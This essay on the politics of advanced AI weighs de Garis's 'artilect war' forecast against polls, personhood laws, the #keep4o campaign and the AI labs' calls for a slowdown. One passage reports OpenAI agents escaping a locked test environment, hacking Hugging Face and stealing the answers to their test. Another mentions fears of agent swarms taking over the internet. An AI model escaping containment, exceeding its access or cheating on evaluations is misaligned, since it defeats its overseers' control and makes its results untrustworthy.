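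The strongest reason to expect conflict is that AI rights could harm humans. A company could copy an AI system a million times overnight, and if each copy had a vote, humans would soon be a minority of voters. Opponents of AI rights would therefore have a deadline something like the Terrans', because once humans were a minority, they couldn't vote to take the rights back.

However, a country could grant AI systems some rights without granting them all. It could ban needless cruelty to them, which might require little sacrifice, while denying them the vote. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that letting advanced AI systems own property and sign contracts could make them easier to hold to account, because they would have something to lose. Hoel and Aguirre would rather avoid the problem by building networks with minimal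 capacity for consciousness. If that worked, nobody would have to choose between human interests and the machines', but without a test for consciousness, the builders couldn't prove to doubters that it had worked.

### Belief in sentience and support for rights

Americans already disagree about whether AI could ever be sentient, but the size of each group depends on the wording. In a representative 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 38% said AI sentience was possible, 24% said it was impossible, and the rest were unsure. When Ali Ladak and Caviola asked in a 2025 study whether AI could ever have "real feelings", about 25% said yes and 44% said no.

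AI researchers and the public give similar estimates of when AI might have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares 582 AI researchers with 838 American adults. The median researcher put the chance of this happening by 2034 at 25%, and the median member of the public put it at 30%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%.

Support for AI rights looks weaker in the most recent poll than in the 2023 survey, but the questions were too different to show a decline. In the 2023 survey, 38% favoured some legal rights for AI. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters by Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights, 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood, while 77% said AI should always be a tool under human control. Respondents could have chosen "tool" to keep humans in charge, whether or not they believed AI could have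 feelings, and the 77% may include both people who want superintelligence and people who dread it.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a November survey of the public and of people who work on AI and language technologies. About half of each group strongly rejected the idea that AI is or will become capable of thought and consciousness. Fewer of the practitioners, 42%, strongly rejected the idea that AI would ever need protections like human rights. Another 17% rejected it more weakly, 21% were neutral, and about a fifth were more favourable.

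Like the votes of de Garis's lecture audiences, these surveys show that people disagree but not how much they care.

### Laws that deny personhood

According to AI Frontiers, lawmakers in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood or declare AI incapable of consciousness, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted laws against AI personhood. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties, which companies have as well as people.

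A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" (*Idaho Legislation*). The debate at the time was mainly about environmentalism and animal rights. More recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin focus on AI. They call it "non-sentient" and would bar it from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio sponsor, cites the doctrine that God made only humans in his image, and says that a donkey wouldn't become human by learning to speak. Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma Republican, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people trying to marry their AI companions (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

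These bills have met very little resistance. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) gives Tennessee's votes as 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. In both states, the House votes in favour outnumbered the chamber's Republicans, so some Democrats must have supported the bills. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that the Democrat Adrielle Camuel is proposing a similar law in Kentucky, which would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

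A New Jersey bill from October 2026 would make it easier for injured users to sue chatbot companies. It follows a model law from consumer groups that treats chatbots as products rather than people, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Sponsors can support such measures without an opinion on whether machines have feelings.

The laws change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising any. But they could still draw the issue into the abortion dispute, because *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states that have denied AI personhood have also passed laws declaring that embryos are people. If voters came to see the two questions as one, they could divide over AI as they already do over abortion. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the left to take up the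 cause of digital minds eventually, but to hesitate at first because it distrusts the technology industry.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had talked to for over a year, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

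The protesters were better prepared this time. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) demanded continued access and cited Anthropic's promise to preserve its old models. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a "global coalition of AI users and developers". OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule.

Many of these people felt they were losing someone. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user mourned an AI friend called Hugh, having had no chance to say goodbye.

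When the protesters wrote about rights, however, they mostly meant their own. Lai found demands for consent and choice in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" to describe losing a choice, and in about 15% of posts that complained about the loss mildly or not at all. Only 31 posts used such words, so the difference is suggestive at best.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights and fair treatment. Brakel notes that some campaigners also said the retirement violated the model's own rights.

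The campaign supports Caviola's claim that affection for an AI can bring people into politics, at least in a small way. It also shows how such affection could conflict with safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Wu reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. In July 2026, roon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees about controlling the speed of AI development. He evidently wanted more caution about future systems but had no sympathy for GPT-4o.

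For several months, the Keep4o users were a tiny, organised camp that acted together on a common demand. However, OpenAI could have met that demand by leaving one old model running, and people could sign the petition without agreeing that the model was conscious.

The groups that do campaign for AI rights have even less influence. They include the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights, which compares bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* describes a 2026 round of grants from Longview Philanthropy for work on potential AI sentience, but these grants pay for research and new organisations, not election campaigns. The lopsided votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee suggest that few legislators fear losing their seats over AI rights.

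Their opponents can win those votes, but they aren't a single group either. A legislator who cites scripture, a consumer group that wants to sue chatbot companies and an institute that fears superintelligence can all support the same ban on AI personhood. They have no common organisation and would disagree about most other AI laws.

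## Who wants superintelligence, and how many they are

A war over artilects would require people determined to build them. When de Garis polled his lecture audiences, roughly half voted to build artilects despite the danger, the position he calls Cosmist. When pollsters asked the American public a similar question, about one person in twenty wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. In the second half of 2026, many of the people building such AI asked governments to help slow them down.

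### Four reasons to build

People who support the development of powerful AI want different things from it. Successionists would welcome machines that took over from humanity, or at least wouldn't mind. Others want superintelligence to help people, for example by curing diseases. Many more want useful AI, such as a program that reads X-rays, and have no wish for anything that surpasses humans. Some engineers would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but work on it because they expect a rival to build it if they don't.

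Suppose every government signed a treaty against superintelligence and could detect any cheating. The successionist would be appalled, because the treaty would keep greater minds from existing. A man who wanted a cure for his daughter's illness would also be upset, but governments could offer him a medical AI well short of superintelligence. The radiologist would hardly notice, and the reluctant engineer would be relieved. Only the successionist has a reason to fight for the machines themselves, so a forecast that counts all four as Cosmists will greatly overestimate how many people would fight.

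Real people often have more than one reason. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he argues that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian governments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, sounds more like the reluctant engineer. In a comment reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Gao calls the competition a "deadly race" that nobody is willing to leave alone.

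### Successionists and accelerationists

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, is probably the most eminent successionist. In 2023 he wrote that we should "prepare for, but not fear," humanity's succession by AI, which he considers inevitable. He gave the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

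1. No government or organisation can make all of humanity follow one plan.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step is open to Whitby's objection that the cleverest people don't rule human societies. The first is the most politically interesting because it is a claim about what governments can agree on, and a working treaty would refute it. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton doesn't fear it because he thinks people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them. That will persuade some people, but these offspring would also replace other people's children, which parents don't usually expect of their own.

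Daniel Faggella, whose nine-box grid has a column for people who want greater minds to succeed us, sets a higher standard for the machines than Sutton does. His "worthy successor" would have to be so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. This gives him a reason for caution that Sutton doesn't have, and he supported the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked for ways to control the speed of development. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Faggella describes the letter as a move towards the middle, between international tyranny and hurling uncontrollable AI "into the world in all directions".

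Nobody has a reliable count of successionists. Faggella gathered about a hundred people at a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 to discuss worthy successors, but some may have come out of curiosity, and people can hold the view without attending such events. Successionists have prominent advocates but no political party or mass organisation.

Effective accelerationism is better known. Its leading theorist is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* is hostile to the movement but quotes him at length. Verdon starts from the physical law that usable energy turns into useless heat over time. He thinks life arose because it speeds this up, that intelligent life does so faster, and that a civilisation spread across galaxies would do it faster still. He concludes that people should go along with the "will of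 the universe" by building more powerful technology and capturing more energy.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a physical tendency gives nobody a duty to help it along. But the movement's practical programme doesn't depend much on the physics. Its supporters want rapid growth, more people, settlements in space, and many competing AI systems with little government interference. They expect good systems to keep bad ones in check.

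Verdon doesn't quite fit de Garis's definition of a Cosmist, because a Cosmist accepts a risk of extinction, while Verdon puts the probability of such a catastrophe at "zero or near zero". Marc Andreessen likewise says that AI won't destroy the world and may save it. If evidence of danger changed their minds, they might want AI development to stop. But Verdon and a co-author say that their movement feels "no particular allegiance" to biology as the basis of life and intelligence, and someone who doesn't mind whether the future is biological would have less reason to stop. The movement could therefore split if its members came to believe that the risk was large.

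It's also hard to say how many accelerationists there are. People usually join by adding "e/acc" to their names on social media and can leave by deleting it. A follower count would mix committed activists with people who enjoyed the jokes. The movement meets part of the definition of a camp, since its supporters share a position and campaign for it.

### What the polls ask

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. According to its report, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

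With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error on a figure of 5% is about one percentage point either way. Five percent of American adults would be some 13 million people, though careless answers distort a figure this small more than they would a larger one. The 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who might welcome it once it was proved safe. De Garis's Terrans think such a proof is impossible, so for them the two positions are equivalent, but many respondents presumably expect engineers to find one.

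Polls that ask about a ban get similar results. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British adults supported a law against developing smarter-than-human AI. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% of Americans supported a ban on such AI.

Small changes in a survey question can give very different impressions of the same public. In the Future of Life Institute's full report on its 2025 survey (2025), a majority considered the benefits of advanced AI a good reason to develop it, and a majority also considered the risks a good reason not to, so enthusiasts and opponents could each quote a result that supports them. Two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity, but the question specified AI developed "without proper safeguards", so an optimist who trusts the safeguards could agree.

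Pollsters have also asked Americans about AI in general. April's *AI poll results* (2026) and a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) cover regulation. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll about people's hopes and fears.

| American poll | Subject of the question | Answer most favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
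| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 5% "as quickly as possible" |
| *AI poll results*, April 2026 | Whether to regulate AI more or less | 4% less |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 people | Whether government has done too much or too little to regulate AI | 8% too much |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | AI's long-term effects on society | 25% optimistic |

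Five times as many people answer favourably when asked about hope as when asked about building superhuman AI quickly. Even optimists often have reservations, since 71% of respondents in the same Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was developing too fast. People who want less regulation don't necessarily want superintelligence either, as some may simply dislike regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 13% of people who don't use AI said the government had done too much, compared with 6% of heavy users, although only 253 non-users answered.

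To find successionists, a pollster would have to ask whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity. The pollsters in the table didn't ask this or anything close to it. Even the 5% who want superhuman AI as quickly as possible may include people with cancer who hope it will find a treatment in time and who don't want it to replace humanity.

De Garis's audiences were much more favourable, with at least 40% usually voting yes. In the 2025 survey, 31% of respondents chose neither the fastest development nor a halt until superintelligence was proven safe. Even if all of them had joined the 5% who chose the fastest development in voting yes, the total would have been only 36%. The questions differ, and de Garis's listeners had no middle option, but the gap suggests that a self-selected audience and a speaker who loved the idea account for much of his even split. His original guess of about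 10% Cosmists now looks like a much better estimate for the general public than the votes.

### The builders ask for limits

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident had forced the company to pause training models. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

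A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

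The signatories were still a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz reprints an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that they made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operation. But they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The 96% who hadn't signed weren't necessarily opposed, since many work in sales or recruitment and the count dates from the day of publication.

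The signatories disagreed about the future. Vie McCoy of OpenAI looks forward to a "pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and promised accelerationist followers to fight against a permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wants governments to be able to ban AI development indefinitely if they need to. Both signed the letter, though de Garis would put them on opposite sides of a war. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants superintelligence stopped, thought the wording much too soft. He compared it to a statement by engineers who disagree over whether a bridge will collapse and begin by praising the commutes it could provide.

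Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

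His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, they would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

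Amodei himself points out that if American companies were eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals, they could slow down on their own for eight months without falling behind, but a longer delay would need China's cooperation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought even a shorter delay would help America's adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. In an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he called the public's fears a growing "panic".

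*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block dangerous training or releases, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

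On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The two warned that even a perfectly aligned AI that was vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

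Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argues that an audit costs much the same whether a model earns billions or almost nothing, so large companies can afford it and small ones can't. Lawmakers could partly address this by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, as Amodei intends, but a start-up would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

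### Are the builders Cosmists?

De Garis expected company heads to defend their products fiercely and alarmed researchers to resign, leaving the laboratories to the Cosmists. Instead, hundreds of alarmed researchers have stayed and signed a public letter, and several of their bosses have asked the government for power over them. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who repeatedly clash with company strategy and who would have to agree to any deal with Washington.

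The OpenAI proposal is especially hard to reconcile with De Garis's forecast. He thought Cosmism would inspire engineers too much for them to stop just short of building the artilect. Altman and Brockman now want the world to agree on stopping points, although they expect companies to pass each one after proving their safeguards. They say the danger is a reason to hold the machine back, while a true Cosmist would accept that danger in order to build it.

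A Terran could reply that none of them has stopped building. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), moved more than 100 staff to safety work. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to improve the next. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that this is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. A company has good reason to wait less when its competitors don't wait, but a Terran could still object that the machines are being built.

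Amodei also writes that people can make the risks of AI "very small" but never precisely zero. Most people accept that about cars and medicines, but de Garis's Terrans won't accept any risk of extinction, so they would oppose Amodei even if Congress passed every rule he has proposed. Opponents of superintelligence also have little reason to care whether its builder wanted to create a god, cure cancer or beat China.

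Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous, but objects that Amodei wants to manage the pace of a race his own company is winning. This objection to who decides resembles the Terrans' complaint that a few enthusiasts are gambling with everyone's lives, and it would apply even to a cautious company.

Opponents will act on what they believe the builders are doing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares the expectation of powerful AI to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He argues that people may mobilise against AI, and others may mobilise in response, before the AI they expect has been built. If enough people saw Amodei as a Cosmist, they could start a conflict with him that his actual opinions wouldn't justify.

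Each answer is right about a different part of the forecast. Continued building creates an obvious risk that somebody will build superintelligence against most people's wishes. But de Garis also predicted a group that would rather fight than give the project up. People who mean to fight a ban don't usually help draft the powers to impose one, so the builders' requests are good evidence that most of their leaders don't belong to such a group.

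A law that blocked a model the companies wanted to train would be a much better test of de Garis's view of them. He would have been badly wrong if they obeyed it, and largely right if they moved the work abroad or hid it. By early December the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House, and VandeHei and Allen could find no new law since Amodei's September essay.

### Numbers and power

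De Garis could accept nearly all of the polling evidence and still expect a war, because he thought a few hundred Cosmists in a space colony would be enough. A few rich people on Earth might also be enough, since they would only need to keep building, not to persuade the public.

Because no law limits superintelligence, its builders can carry on until somebody stops them, while its opponents have to pass limits, enforce them and persuade other countries to do the same. The industry can use money to make this harder, and it already spends heavily on elections. According to Karpf, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. The prospect of such sums gives investors a motive to keep the work going even if they have never thought about humanity's successors.

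Rich people can also be unpopular, which limits what their money buys. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the current AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". The leaders also depend on their scientists, and an owner who openly called human extinction an acceptable result of building superintelligence would probably lose many of the researchers needed to build it.

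That second check may not last. The researchers have influence because they are hard to replace, and they are building systems that do more and more of their work. If AI could do nearly all AI research, an owner might need only a few dozen loyal people, and a few dozen successionists are much easier to find than several thousand. A small camp could then become more dangerous without growing. This is a reason to care about rules on AI that improves AI, regardless of poll results.

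But such a camp would still be much easier to stop than de Garis's colonists. The most powerful AI needs enormous data centres, which nobody can hide on an asteroid and which depend on electricity, cooling and a steady supply of advanced chips. A government could stop the work by cutting off the power, without killing anyone. The owners could go to court or move to a friendlier country, but they have no army. To fight a war as the Cosmists would, they would need a government willing to fight for their data centres, and that government might want superintelligence only because it feared another country would get it first.

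## What opponents of AI object to, and whether parties divide over it

De Garis's Terrans oppose artilects because they want humanity to survive. Some real opponents of superintelligence share that motive, but the opposition that won the most votes in the United States in 2026 was to data centres, mainly over electricity prices. The difference affects the risk of violence, because a company can settle a dispute over electricity prices by paying the extra cost but has nothing comparable to offer people who expect its product to kill everyone.

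### What people worry about

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people every year since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results as percentages of American adults:

| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
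| More concern than excitement | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| As much of one as of the other | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excitement than concern | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Concern jumped by 14 points in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly moved since, although AI has improved enormously in those three years. De Garis expected unease to grow with each new generation of machines. The plateau is only weak evidence against this, because someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Concern has kept rising among young adults, however. Worry about lost jobs is rising too.

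The words "daily life" probably make people think of offices and classrooms rather than artilects. Polls that name particular dangers suggest that more people worry about work than about extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about the energy it uses. In a YouGov poll that summer, 43% were concerned that AI might end the human race. The two polls used different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide. Although 43% is a large share, people who are concerned about extinction may still vote based on other issues, such as the price of electricity.

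The 2026 election campaigns concentrated on AI's more immediate dangers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, lists job losses, utility bills and the safety of children who talk to chatbots, but not human survival, as issues that candidates of both parties campaigned on.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters' anger was more general than that. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports Mamo's impression that people felt the world was spinning faster and was "less and less in their control". Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared spending years and going into debt to learn a trade, only for AI to take the work. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, had heard much the same from students who were skilled programmers.

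This only partly resembles the Terrans' fear of the suddenly unfamiliar. According to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, much of the popular debate in 2025 set humans against machines. The article's examples concern jobs and customer service rather than species dominance: writers, teachers and programmers who lose their jobs, and customers who find it degrading to have to talk to an AI support agent. Those customers want a human to answer the phone, and that wish could be met or denied whether or not superintelligent machines exist.

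### Where experts part ways

De Garis's two camps agree about the danger and disagree about whether artilects are worth the risk. Real experts tend to disagree more about the danger than about whether AI is worth it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme, said about the risks of AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and value judgements. This produced 1,943 conclusions with the reasoning behind each. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

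The researchers then paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one and identified the premises on which they conflicted. They set aside any conflict that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one. On whether AI might destroy humanity, 40% of the remaining disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about the risk. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks that people's own AI assistants will protect them from hostile systems, much as spam filters protect them from junk email. Yampolskiy compares permanently controlling a self-modifying machine to building a perpetual motion machine, and points out that humanity would get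 no second attempt after an extinction. Like the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, LeCun isn't quite a Cosmist, because he denies that the risk is large.

In arguments about jobs, forecasts alone accounted for nearly half of the basic disagreements. Values had their largest share in arguments about AI companions, at about a third, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. In one of those arguments, a guest accepted that chatbots had made people less lonely but doubted that relief from an artificial friend was the right thing to measure. This fits Caviola's warning that affection for AI could cause divisions that evidence can't settle.

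Koçak and colleagues think that evidence can gradually settle disagreements about forecasts and causes, which should make a war less likely. But the most decisive evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence would come from building one. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample, and a few successionists among hundreds of speakers would barely change these percentages, though they could matter a great deal in a conflict. Koçak and colleagues also warn that arguments about forecasts may harden into arguments about identity, which in the United States usually means party identity.

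### Voters and politicians

Among ordinary Americans, worry about AI doesn't follow party lines. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, but a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025 found the two parties' supporters only one point apart (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Tech Brew (2025) lists three other pollsters who found similar agreement. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that majorities across party lines in the summer 2026 Annenberg survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

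In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how confident they were in the government and in companies. Its report *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the answers with those from 2024.

| Percentage of each party's supporters | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| The same, 2025 | 50 | 51 |
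| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, 2024 | 70 | 54 |
| The same, 2026 | 61 | 74 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 | 60 | 59 |
| The same, 2026 | 53 | 65 |

Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and Democrats replaced Republicans as the party more distrustful of the government. That looks like ordinary partisanship and will probably reverse under the next Democratic president. The gap between the parties in distrust of companies also grew, from one point to twelve. This may also reflect Democrats' opinion of Trump, because so many technology executives befriended him, but it could outlast his presidency if Democrats come to think of AI as a Republican industry.

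Two attempts to measure politicians' positions on AI give conflicting results. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. But *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), by the consultancy Penta, placed candidates on a scale from −100 (maximum regulation) to +100 (minimum regulation). Democrats averaged −31.1 and Republicans +34.1, with little overlap between the parties.

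The two ratings may differ partly because they covered different politicians. Newsweek used the votes and statements of people already in Congress, where AI bills have often had sponsors from both parties, while Penta included newcomers, whom it could judge only by their campaign promises. Either way, politicians seem to be more divided by party than voters are. Voters often learn what their party believes from its politicians, so they could become more divided too. Politicians could also change their positions to keep their seats, as some already have over data centres.

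### Six factions and one statement

In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) counts six groups in American AI politics. The *Tech Right* is mostly investors and executives who want one light federal law to replace state laws. The *AI Safety* faction fears a catastrophe and wants binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models. *AI Populists* on the left object to who controls AI more than to the technology itself. *MAGA Populists* are Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies. The *AI Ethics* faction has influence but spends nothing on elections, and *Pragmatists* work on the wording of bills.

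None of the six factions is a party of Terrans. The safety faction comes closest, but Anthropic gave $40 million to the faction's main organisation. De Garis didn't foresee an AI developer funding the campaign to restrain AI developers, and a Terran would distrust the arrangement. The AI Populists would also be poor recruits to the Terran cause, because many of them might accept very powerful machines under public ownership.

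The clearest Terran demand came from outside these campaign groups. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to Barack Obama. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, also signed.

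People who disagree about nearly everything else can evidently agree on this statement. Postrel expected such alliances between left and right to break up once the allies had to describe the world they wanted. The statement avoids that problem because its signatories only had to agree on what should not happen. The ban it proposes is also weaker than a Terran ban, because many of the signatories would presumably lift it if scientists solved the problem of control. And signing a statement takes little effort, so it's weak evidence that Bannon and Rice would campaign together, let alone fight on the same side.

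The quarrel on the American right is more serious, because both sides support the same president. David Sacks and the technology investors want rapid development with few rules, and in December 2025 they got an executive order against state AI laws. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht called the order controversial and expected an "accelerationist coalition" to spend early 2026 trying to turn it into law. According to Schneier on Security, the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states, from South Dakota to California. Bannon's followers have more in common with left-wing populists on AI than with Sacks. If AI divides Trump's own coalition, the dispute does not follow party lines.

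### The fight over data centres

A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and nearby residents see the pylons and cooling plant but get few of the jobs. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, counted 142 local groups in 24 states that opposed such projects between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that opposition blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion in that period, then blocked or delayed another $98 billion worth in the next three months. These figures are the announced values of whole projects, and a delay may last only a few months, so the real losses were much smaller. Republicans made up 55% of the elected officials who publicly opposed a project in the first period.

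By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to a Gallup survey that Newsweek cites. On 3 November, voters in 41 local contests approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter (Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026). Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

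Communities that choose to hold such a vote are likely to be angry already, so the country as a whole is less angry than 40 out of 41 suggests. But the result is still remarkable for a political issue that hardly existed two years earlier.

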